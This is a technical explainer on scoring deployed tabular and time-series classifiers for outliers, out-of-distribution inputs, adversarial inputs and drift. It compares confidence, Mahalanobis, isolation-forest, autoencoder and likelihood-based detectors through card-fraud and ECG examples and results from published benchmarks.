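# Detecting adversarial inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and drift in deployed classifiers for tabular and time-series data

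## What does a detector do for a deployed classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on examples whose classes they already know, then deploy it on new inputs. A card issuer's classifier reads one row about a payment (amount, hour, merchant type, country, days since the previous purchase) and returns "legitimate" or "fraudulent". A hospital's classifier reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), the voltage trace of a heartbeat, and returns "normal" or the name of a rhythm disorder. Developers can expect either classifier to work well only while new inputs resemble its training data. A detector is a second program that checks whether they resemble it closely enough and raises an alarm when they don't. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens after an alarm.

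According to Seldon's *Overview*, the software company's Python library Alibi Detect includes detectors for tables, time series, images and text. Seldon lists ten methods for outliers (unusual inputs), two for adversarial inputs (altered on purpose) and thirteen for drift (change over time).

### A class for every input

A typical neural classifier computes one number $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and converts these numbers into shares with the softmax function:

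$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The shares add up to 1 for any $x$, and none of them stands for "something else". The classifier therefore labels a recording from a loose electrode as a normal beat or one of the listed disorders. Developers who use this design expect test data to come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption.

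For a large family of networks, the largest share, usually called the confidence, rises towards 100% as an input is scaled up far beyond the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks whose units output $\max(0,t)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every $f_k$ is a linear function plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, then beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in a single region, so the gap between the largest $f_k$ and the rest grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If the gap between two classes is $0.1\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$. The proof covers almost every $x$ and requires only that no two classes have the same linear part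 within a region. Dividing all the $f_k$ by a constant, a common way to soften confidence, does not change the limit. The theorem needs inputs without an upper bound, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but payment amounts have no upper bound unless the preprocessing imposes one.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the argument to a case closer to tabular data, where a single feature grows while the others stay fixed. This is roughly what happens when a system starts recording euros as cents. They examined confidence and subtler measures of uncertainty, including the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. Under mild conditions, all of these measures level off at a fixed value as the feature grows, so they no longer reflect how far the input is from the training data.

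Many classifiers for tables are built from decision trees instead, and the evidence on these is more mixed. A tree sends each row to a leaf and returns the value stored there, so it treats a payment of a million euros like the largest payments in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) notes that trees which predict numbers often become overconfident in this way. For classification, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests that unusual rows tend to land in leaves where several classes mix, which raises the uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) found that groups of boosted tree models do detect anomalous inputs. A tree model's uncertainty may therefore be a useful warning,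 but its developers would have to measure how useful.

The newest option is the tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN. It is pretrained, and it classifies new rows by reading a labelled table as context, without retraining. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that pretraining always draws the context and the new rows from the same source, and that the model can fail silently when their sources differ. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three public tables about credit, voting and lead in children's blood. They report that AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on people unlike those in the context, although their breakdown by type of pretraining also shows a few slight gains.

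### Four kinds of abnormality

Suppose the issuer trained its classifier on last year's payments by private customers in Spain.

An **outlier** is a rare but genuine draw from that same population, such as one of these customers buying a grand piano. An **out-of-distribution (OOD) input** comes from a different population, such as a payment with a company fuel card, which the issuer did not offer last year. The opposite of OOD is **in-distribution (ID)**. Most research on OOD detection covers a narrower case, an input whose true class is missing from the training data, such as a rhythm disorder that no patient in the ECG training set had.

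An **adversarial input** is one that somebody has altered to make the classifier err. For example, a thief with a stolen card who wants 900 euros' worth of electronics might split the purchase in three, wait for the afternoon and pick a shop that the cardholder uses, until the classifier labels the fraudulent payments "legitimate". Fraud alone does not make a payment adversarial, out-of-distribution or a sign of drift, because the classifier learned from examples of fraud.

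**Drift** is a change in the distribution of the data over time. For example, customers may move from shops to online stores over a year. Each payment still looks familiar, so the change in the mix is visible only across many payments.

The terms "outlier" and "anomaly" are not used consistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines outliers as improbable draws from the distribution of normal data and anomalies as draws from a different distribution, but observes that other papers use the words interchangeably. Yang and colleagues reserve "outlier detection" for searching a finished dataset, with no separate training stage. Alibi Detect uses "outlier detection" for both improbable draws and draws from a different distribution. This is practical because a detector that flags one improbable row usually can't tell which distribution produced it. Adversarial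 inputs pose a different problem because an attacker has a strong incentive to choose ordinary values.

### Three kinds of drift

Write $P(x,y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and true classes $y$. The slides of EuroPython's *Protecting Your Machine Learning Against Drift* start from the two ways of factoring it:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Seldon's *Drift Detection* names the kinds of drift after the factor that changes. In covariate drift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, customers may buy more online, but an online purchase with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In prior drift, the class frequencies, $P(y)$, change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. This happens if a leak of card numbers doubles the amount of fraud but the new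 frauds look like the old ones. In concept drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. If thieves switch to small grocery purchases, for instance, rows that used to be harmless are now often fraudulent.

The kinds of drift overlap, because a change in class frequencies can also change $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose night-time purchases of electronics make up 20% of frauds and 1% of legitimate payments. If 0.5% of all payments are fraudulent, the probability that such a purchase is fraudulent is 9.1%. After the leak, when 1% of payments are fraudulent, the probability rises to 16.8%. Seldon gives a medical example in which a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak, although the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

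The issuer could track the classifier's accuracy if it had the true labels, but these tend to arrive late, when a cardholder disputes a charge, or never. Without them, a detector can compare new inputs with earlier ones or use a proxy, such as the share of payments that the classifier marks as fraudulent. Neither method can detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$ that leaves $P(x)$ unchanged, because the classifier receives the same mix of inputs and returns the same mix of answers.

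### Reference data, score, threshold, action

A detector has four parts: a score, reference data (a sample of normal data for comparison), a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm, and the action that follows. Detectors differ mostly in the score.

The isolation forest is one of the simplest detectors for tabular data. It picks a column at random, splits the rows at a random value in that column, and repeats this until each row is isolated. These splits form a tree, and an unusual row takes few splits to isolate. The forest contains 100 trees by default, and a row's score is based on its average number of splits across them. According to Seldon's *Isolation Forest*, Alibi Detect users fit the forest on training data and set a threshold, and the detector then reports whether each new row is an outlier.

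Setting the threshold is the hard part. For this detector, Seldon suggests taking a batch of normal and abnormal data and entering the approximate percentage that is normal. If 99.5% of the rows are normal and the user enters 95, the detector flags 5% of the batch, ten times the share that is abnormal. Other detectors in the library instead accept a target false positive rate, the share of normal inputs the user is willing to see flagged. According to *FoMo X* (2026), choosing a detector, its settings and its threshold without labelled examples often takes most of the effort.

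If a detector first compresses its inputs with a trained model, Seldon advises training that model on one sample and keeping another as the reference. Otherwise the model fits the reference rows too closely, and new normal data look different from them. When a detector flags a single input, the card issuer might hold the payment until the customer confirms it, and the hospital might pass the ECG to a cardiologist. A drift alarm calls for a slower response, such as labelling a few hundred recent payments by hand to check whether the classifier still works.

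A detector for outliers, OOD inputs or adversarial inputs scores one input at a time, early enough to stop a suspicious payment, for example. A drift detector scores a batch. It typically runs a two-sample test, which computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the batch and the reference data came from the same distribution. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05, which is also the false alarm rate on batches without drift.

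Checking inputs in batches can reveal changes that are undetectable from a single input. Suppose a single-input detector flags 5% of normal payments, so one flag is weak evidence of a problem. In a batch of 1,000 independent normal payments, it would raise about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. A batch with 80 flags is therefore strong evidence of a change, even if nobody can tell which payments account for the extra 30. However, the batch has to fill before it can be checked, and the alarm doesn't justify stopping any particular payment.

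### Counting the errors

The table shows a made-up day of 10,000 payments, 100 of them abnormal, sorted by the score of a detector.

| Score | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 60 | 99 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 396 |
| below 0.5 | 20 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 80 of the 100 abnormal payments, a **true positive rate (TPR)** of 80%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, a **false positive rate (FPR)** of 5%. **Precision**, the share of flagged payments that are abnormal, is 80 of 575, or 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the TPR to 60% and the FPR to 1%, and increases precision to 38%.

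**AUROC** does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. If payments in the same row of the table are treated as tied, the AUROC is 0.89, yet the same detector has a precision of only 14% at the threshold of 0.5. Precision depends heavily on how rare abnormal inputs are, while AUROC, TPR and FPR do not. On a day with 10 abnormal payments instead of 100, and all else equal, the same threshold yields 8 correct alarms among 503, a precision of 1.6%. Whoever staffs the review desk needs to know the precision, which cannot be calculated from AUROC alone.

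Which inputs count as "positive" also varies between papers. Yang and colleagues call the normal inputs positive when they describe anomaly detection. "FPR at 95% TPR" then means the share of abnormal inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones.

### What an attacker may know

A TPR for adversarial inputs means little unless we know what the attacker knew. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most send queries and see the results. For example, a thief might try small variations of a payment and note which ones go through. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. A grey-box attacker knows something in between.

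A detector is a second component that an attacker may or may not know about. The grey-box attacker who matters most here knows the classifier completely but does not know the detector. An **adaptive attack** takes the detector into account and searches for an input that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box and says developers should test any defence against strong ones, because past defences have looked sound under weak attacks and later failed.

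### How tables and time series differ from images

Researchers developed most of these methods on images. The survey by Yang and colleagues draws its examples from vision and leaves out anomalies that depend on context, though it notes that these are common in time series. Other kinds of data lack several useful properties that images have.

Pixels are all numbers on one scale, but a payment mixes amounts with merchant codes, which are labels written as digits, so the difference between two codes means nothing. Even the numeric columns have no natural distance in common. For example, a payment of 20 euros at 14:00 is 30 euros away from one of 50 euros at the same hour, and 11 hours away from one of 20 euros at 03:00. The night-time payment is the nearer one if time is measured in hours (11 against 30), but much the farther one if time is measured in minutes (660 against 30). The results of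 a detector that relies on nearest neighbours therefore depend on the units chosen when the table was prepared.

Tabular data must also satisfy rules. For example, a card cannot be older than its account, and a total must equal the sum of its items. An attack that slightly changes every pixel still produces an image, but one that slightly changes every value in a row can produce a row that no payment system would emit. NIST reports this problem in network security, where attacks designed for continuous data produced infeasible examples. These rules also complicate detection, because tests that examine one column at a time miss values that are each ordinary but impossible together.

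In a time series, the order of the values matters. A heartbeat recording shifted by a few hundredths of a second differs from the original at nearly every point, though a cardiologist would read it the same way. Whether a reading is alarming also depends on context, since a pulse of 150 is normal on a treadmill but not in a sleeping patient. Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand independent draws, and a two-sample test that assumes independence will tend to raise too many false alarms.

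## How is a single input scored as out-of-distribution?

Every score relies on an assumption about how out-of-distribution inputs differ from the reference data, so the choice of score determines which of these inputs a detector can catch. For all the scores below, a higher value means a more abnormal input, though some papers use the opposite sign.

To compare scores, suppose the issuer's table has two columns, the amount of the payment and the customer's average amount so far, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Big spenders tend to make big payments, so the columns have a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) is a fairly ordinary payment by a big spender. The point (2, −2) is an equally large payment by someone who normally spends very little. The point (20, 20) is the kind of row that arrives after a software update starts recording both columns in cents. A good score would be low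 for the first point and high for the other two.

### The classifier's own confidence

The cheapest score needs no second model. It subtracts the largest softmax share from 1:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

Using a classifier's top probability as the score assumes that the classifier is less sure of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this on images, text and speech. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher values. The score can therefore rank inputs well even when the probability is misleadingly high, so the issuer should set the threshold from the scores of normal payments instead of picking a round number such as 90%.

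Their weakest result, an AUROC of 0.61, came from a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on the Wall Street Journal and tested it on blogs, which are close to newspaper text in style. Its top probability averaged 93% on the blogs. The score also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. A payment halfway between typical fraud and typical shopping gets a high score even if the training data contain thousands like it.

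Far from the training data the score fails for another reason. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, $s(x)$ tends to 0 for a ReLU network as an input grows, so the payment recorded in cents may get one of the lowest scores of the day. They conclude that no method working only on the classifier's outputs can identify such inputs. The cause is the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each class output is a sum over the training examples $x_l$:

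$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Every term shrinks with distance, so each $f_k$ is close to 0 far from all the examples, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues propose training on added noise inputs and penalising high confidence on them. A stronger version searches near each noise input for the point of highest confidence and penalises the network there. This reduced overconfidence on noise and on unrelated images, but they designed it for inputs with fixed bounds.

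### Distance from the reference data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean $\mu$ of the reference data, in units that depend on the direction:

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair. For the two payment columns,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2(x) = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2}{0.19}$$

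The big spender's payment, at (2, 2), and the low spender's large payment, at (2, −2), are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are $(8-7.2)/0.19 = 4.2$ and $(8+7.2)/0.19 = 80$. These differ because the data vary a lot along the diagonal where both columns rise together (variance 1.9) and very little across it (variance 0.1). If the columns are jointly Gaussian, 12% of normal payments are farther out by this measure than the big spender's, and practically none are farther out than the low spender's large payment. The payment in cents scores 421.

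This score assumes that the normal data form a single ellipse. If the issuer has two groups of customers, such as students and business travellers, the mean may fall in the gap between them. A payment near the mean would then score near 0, even though no customer has made one like it.

Unlike the textbook formula, the `Mahalanobis` class in Alibi Detect first projects the data onto a few principal components (three by default), which are the directions in which the data vary most. In the example, a detector that kept only one component would keep the diagonal, so the point (2, −2) would land on the mean and score 0 instead of 80. Dropping components makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate, but it removes the directions in which broken correlations show up.

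The detector also learns online. According to Seldon's *Mahalanobis Distance*, it starts without knowledge of the data and updates its mean and covariance every time the scoring function is called, even when the user is only choosing a threshold. The same payment can therefore get different scores on different days, and a burst of fraud shifts the mean towards the fraudulent payments. To limit this, once the detector has received 100 rows, it clips each column at three standard deviations from the mean before each update. According to Alibi Detect's older documentation, a saved detector keeps its state, so users can run it on normal data before deployment.

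A common variant for neural classifiers replaces the raw columns with the activations $h(x)$ of the network's last layer, computes a mean $\mu_k$ for each class, and takes the distance to the nearest one:

$$s(x) = \min_k\, (h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)$$

This method uses one ellipse per class instead of a single ellipse, but its results depend on how the unfamiliar classes relate to the known ones. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.942 when a classifier of clothing images received handwritten digits. When a classifier of bacterial DNA received fragments from species discovered after the training period, the AUROC was 0.525, barely above chance. They suggest that the new bacteria fall between the known ones on the evolutionary tree, whereas digits look nothing like clothes.

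The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input to its $k$-th closest reference row, $s(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$. It requires no assumption about the shape of the reference data, and a payment in the gap between students and business travellers scores high. However, one distance threshold has to suit all regions. If students' payments are tightly packed and business travellers' payments are spread out, a threshold loose enough for the business travellers misses odd payments near the students. The detector must also keep the reference rows and search them for every payment. Seldon lists neither a nearest-neighbour detector nor a top-probability detector among the library's outlier methods.

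### Number of splits

The isolation forest (`IForest` in Alibi Detect) needs no distance. Liu, Ting and Zhou, who introduced it in 2008, convert the average number of splits $\bar h(x)$ that it takes to isolate a row into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $c(n)$ is the typical number of splits needed to isolate a row in a tree built on $n$ rows, and $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. With 256 rows per tree, $c(n)$ is 10.2. A row that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

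The assumption is that abnormal rows are few and that some column separates them quickly from the rest. Each split uses one column, so the payment at (2, −2), whose two values are each common, usually takes more splits to isolate than its distance from the other payments would suggest. Like other decision trees, these trees treat a value above the training range like the largest value inside it. The score of (20, 20) therefore stays high, unlike a score based on a ReLU network's confidence, but it can't distinguish a large payment from an absurdly large one.

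### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $g$, which compresses a row of $n$ columns into a shorter code, and a decoder $h$, which tries to rebuild the row from the code. Developers train both on normal data and use the remaining error as the score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat x_j)^2, \qquad \hat x = h(g(x))$$

An autoencoder's code is meant to have room only for the regularities of normal data, so rows that lack them should have larger reconstruction errors. Alibi Detect implements this method as `OutlierAE`. Its `OutlierVAE` class uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each row as a Gaussian distribution over codes, and averages the error over several codes drawn from that distribution. Both classes can also report the error for each column, so an analyst at the card issuer can see which columns to examine.

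Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the assumption can fail completely. They begin with principal component analysis, which works like an autoencoder without any nonlinear parts. It keeps the $d$ leading directions of the data as the columns of a matrix $V$ and rebuilds a row as $\hat x = xVV^\top$. Now take any row of the form $a = cV^\top$. Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

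$$aVV^\top = cV^\top VV^\top = cV^\top = a$$

The error is zero however large $c$ is, so the model perfectly rebuilds some rows that are arbitrarily far from all the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder uses the same directions and has the same flaw.

In the payment example with a code of one number, the model rebuilds the normal payment (2, 2) perfectly and turns the abnormal payment (2, −2) into (0, 0), an error of 4. But it also rebuilds (20, 20) perfectly, so it misses that abnormal payment, because the reconstruction error depends only on the distance from the diagonal. The one-component Mahalanobis detector missed (2, −2) instead, because its score depends only on the position along the diagonal. Running both detectors would catch both abnormal payments.

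Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, but Bouman and Heskes show that an autoencoder with ReLU units can extrapolate along a diagonal in the same way. They also trained small networks on artificial two-column tables and found regions of near-perfect reconstruction away from the data. Narrowing the code did not remove the problem. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that a network may also rebuild inputs that lie between two groups of normal data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by corrupting or masking the training inputs, or by forcing the codes into a compact region. Bouman and Heskes are sceptical of several such remedies, and note that adding a memory of normal patterns also makes the network much worse at rebuilding normal data.

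### Mixture models on the code

If abnormal rows can have small reconstruction errors, their codes may still be unusual. Zong and colleagues built a detector on this idea in 2018, which Alibi Detect offers as `OutlierAEGMM`, with a variational version called `OutlierVAEGMM`. The detector joins the code and measures of the reconstruction error into one vector $z(x)$. It then fits a mixture of $K$ Gaussians to these vectors, with weights $\phi_k$, and scores each row by how improbable its vector is:

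$$s(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

With $K = 1$ this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of $z(x)$ plus a constant. Several Gaussians can describe students and business travellers separately. In the payment example, the code of (20, 20) is far from all the others, so that payment gets a high score. The code of (2, −2) is 0, the most common code, so that payment can be detected only by its reconstruction error.

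The method assumes that abnormal rows land in thinly populated parts of this space. The encoder never trained on abnormal rows, though, so nothing forces it to put them there, and Bouman and Heskes report that densities and distances among codes do not always work in practice. Results on tables are also poor so far: over 47 tables, the AUROC of Zong's method averaged 0.65, against 0.80 for the isolation forest, in the tests of Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*

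### Likelihood

A generative model estimates the probability density $p_\theta(x)$ of the normal data, and the natural score is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. One kind, the normalizing flow, converts a row into a vector $z = f(x)$ that follows a standard Gaussian. The density of the row is then

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

where the last term corrects for stretching. Another kind, the autoregressive model, predicts each column from the ones before it and adds up the log-probabilities.

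Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per pixel value and the house numbers only 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way, and averaging five flows did not help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did assign a lower density to the CIFAR-10 images.

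Their explanation is that the pixel values of house numbers have about the same mean as those of the photographs but a smaller variance, so the house numbers sit near the centre, where the density is high. For example, suppose the normal data has $d$ independent Gaussian columns with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data has the same mean but variance 0.8. Under a perfect model of the normal data, the log-density of unfamiliar rows is higher by $0.1d$ on average, while that of normal rows has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. With 10 columns, the difference is 1, the standard deviation is 2.2, and the AUROC is about 0.37. With 3,000 columns, the difference is 300 and the standard deviation is 39, so nearly every unfamiliar row has a higher density than nearly every normal one. A script that filled every field of a payment with its most ordinary value would also produce rows with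 a high density.

*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) identifies two main explanations in the literature, and the calculation illustrates both. They are that simple inputs get high likelihoods and that the densest region can be almost empty of data. With 3,000 columns, normal rows lie about 55 units from the mean. They hardly ever lie as close as 49, where the unfamiliar rows are, even though the density is higher there.

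Kim and colleagues express the condition for this failure in terms of entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If $P$ is the distribution of the normal data and $Q$ that of the unfamiliar data, then for a well-trained model

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] \approx D_{KL}(Q \Vert P) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. The likelihood is misleading on average when the spread of the normal data exceeds that of the out-of-distribution data by more than this divergence. This gap in spread can become very large in high dimensions. As Kim and colleagues compressed images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for one pair of image sets rose from 0.08 to 0.35.

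Most tables have fewer than 100 columns, and these are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. A flow's likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5 on only one of the 47 tables, and most of the 13 competing methods also did worse than chance on that table. The researchers chose the flow's settings by its average AUROC on these same tables, so its results are somewhat inflated, but the failure still seems to be mainly a problem with images and other inputs that have very many related values. A long ECG recording is more like those inputs than a row of payment data is.

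### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues found the same failure in DNA, where the likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C. This share varies among bacteria but says little about whether a species is new. They call such general properties the background and remove their influence by training a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, on corrupted copies of the training data. The score is the difference between the two:

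$$s(x) = -\left[\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)\right]$$

The likelihood-ratio method corrupts a sequence by replacing each letter, typically with probability 0.1 to 0.2, with a different random letter. This destroys the specific patterns but leaves the overall composition (the background) roughly intact. If both models capture the background equally well, and background and patterns are independent, the background terms cancel and only the patterns affect the score. Alibi Detect implements the method as the class `LLR`.

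The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits among clothing images, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers among the CIFAR-10 photographs. It rose less for DNA, probably the more realistic task, from 0.626 to 0.755. The researchers tuned the corruption on a separate set of OOD inputs. A card issuer may not have such a set, but they report that simulated OOD inputs can be used instead.

Because the ratio cancels the background, it may miss an input that is abnormal only in its background, such as an ECG with the right shape and far too much noise. On tabular data, it can even score an abnormal input as more normal than real ones. Suppose the corruption removes all correlation between the two payment columns, so that the background model treats them as independent Gaussians. The score is then −2.7 for (2, 2) and 35 for (2, −2), which is the correct order. But it is −190 for (20, 20), so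 the payment in cents looks more normal than any real one. Both models give that payment almost no probability, but the background model gives it even less because it leaves out the correlation between the columns. The plain likelihood is therefore worth checking as well.

### Units and categories

The table shows how each score changes, if at all, when the issuer converts one column from euros to cents and refits the detector. It also shows how each score handles a categorical column such as merchant type. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with one column for each possible value, containing 1 if that value applies and 0 otherwise.

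| Score | Euros to cents | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | no effect for trees, some for neural networks | as the classifier encodes them |
| Mahalanobis | no effect with all components, large with few | need conversion to numbers |
| Nearest neighbour | large | every mismatch counts the same |
| Isolation forest | none | one-hot columns take up most of the splits |
| Reconstruction error | large | mismatches count for little |
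| Mixture on the code | large, through the encoder | as for reconstruction error |
| Likelihood | same shift for every row | rare values score high |
| Likelihood ratio | none | frequency partly cancels |

Standardising the numeric columns removes most of the differences in the middle column. The choice between an amount and its logarithm still changes the ranking under every score except the likelihood ratio and those based on trees that split at observed values. The isolation forest is affected because it draws split points uniformly across a column's range, and the logarithm changes where they fall. Taking the logarithm also multiplies the likelihood by a factor that varies from row to row, and Kim and colleagues cite a proof that even a perfect density model can fail because of such choices. In the likelihood ratio, this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it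 cancels.

One-hot columns cause problems for distances. If a merchant type occurs in one payment in 1,000, its column has a standard deviation of 0.032. Standardising the column turns the step from 0 to 1 into a step of 32, so the detector flags every such payment whatever its amount. Without standardising, two payments with different merchant types are 1.4 apart in these columns, the same as a difference of 1.4 standard deviations in the amount, whether the types are a baker and a grocer or a baker and a casino. In a squared reconstruction error, confusing one type with another adds at most 2 if the rebuilt values stay between 0 and 1, while an amount that is off by three standard deviations adds 9. The number of columns is a problem for the isolation forest, which chooses columns at random. With 50 merchant types and 5 numeric columns, 10 of every 11 choices are merchant-type columns.

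The `Mahalanobis` class has a more careful option, which gives similar categories similar numbers. Seldon provides two ways to measure similarity. One compares the classifier's average predictions for each category, so a baker and a grocer are close if the classifier predicts similar fraud rates for their payments. However, this makes a casino and a jeweller with the same predicted fraud rate indistinguishable. The other compares the values in the other columns that occur with each category. Multidimensional scaling then places the categories on a numeric scale so that the distances between them match the measured ones as closely as possible.

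The detector can miss a category that never occurred in the reference data. Many encoders give such a category a 0 in every one-hot column. In the reference data these columns always add up to 1, so their sum has no variance and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The library's second implementation, `MahalanobisTorch`, avoids this problem by discarding directions with a variance below one millionth, according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.od.pytorch.mahalanobis*. But this discards the sum, which is 0 instead of 1 in the new row. If the known categories are equally common, the new row differs from the mean only in that direction, so the detector treats the unknown merchant type as average. A rule that raises an alarm for any category outside the known list catches this case before scoring.

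## How well does out-of-distribution detection work on tables?

The better detectors almost perfectly recognise rows from a very different source, but do little better than chance on many milder differences. Researchers rarely have labelled out-of-distribution rows, so they construct them, and how they do so largely determines how hard the test is.

### Intensive-care patients

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, ran one of the first broad tests of out-of-distribution detection on medical tables. Their classifiers used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, which covers a single hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. The researchers computed six statistics over seven stretches of each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH,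 to produce a table with 588 columns.

They made OOD rows in three ways. To imitate corrupted data, they multiplied one random column of the test set by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and repeated this for 100 different columns. To imitate a change of population, they removed a group of patients, such as newborns or emergency admissions, from the training data, then included it in the test data. Finally, they trained on one database and treated patients from the other as OOD.

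Most of the detectors relied on a neural network's uncertainty, measured by its top probability or by the disagreement among several networks. On the corrupted rows, the AUROC of most of these detectors fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew, which fits Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence far from the data. This decline did not occur for an autoencoder or a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, which model the data rather than the classes. These two were also the best at telling the databases apart.

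Every method failed on all the held-out groups except newborns, who differed significantly from the other MIMIC-III patients in 70% of the columns. Elective admissions differed significantly in 64% and still went largely undetected. A group can differ in this many columns and still be hard to detect because a significance test compares averages over thousands of patients, while a detector classifies one patient at a time. If a Gaussian column's mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, a test on samples of this size will easily detect the shift, but the column alone separates individual patients with an AUROC of only 0.53.

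In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023; published in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025) repeated the exercise with newer data and 24 detectors. Seven model the data directly. The other 17 attach to a trained classifier, and the researchers tried each on three neural networks: a plain one (MLP), a ResNet, which adds shortcut connections between layers, and a transformer. The table gives the AUROC of three combinations when the normal patients came from eICU.

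| OOD rows | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | Top probability, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.512 |
| One column × 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.142 |
| One column × 10 | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.405 |
| Other ethnicities, after training on Caucasian patients | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.471 |
| Patients up to 70, after training on older ones | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.463 |

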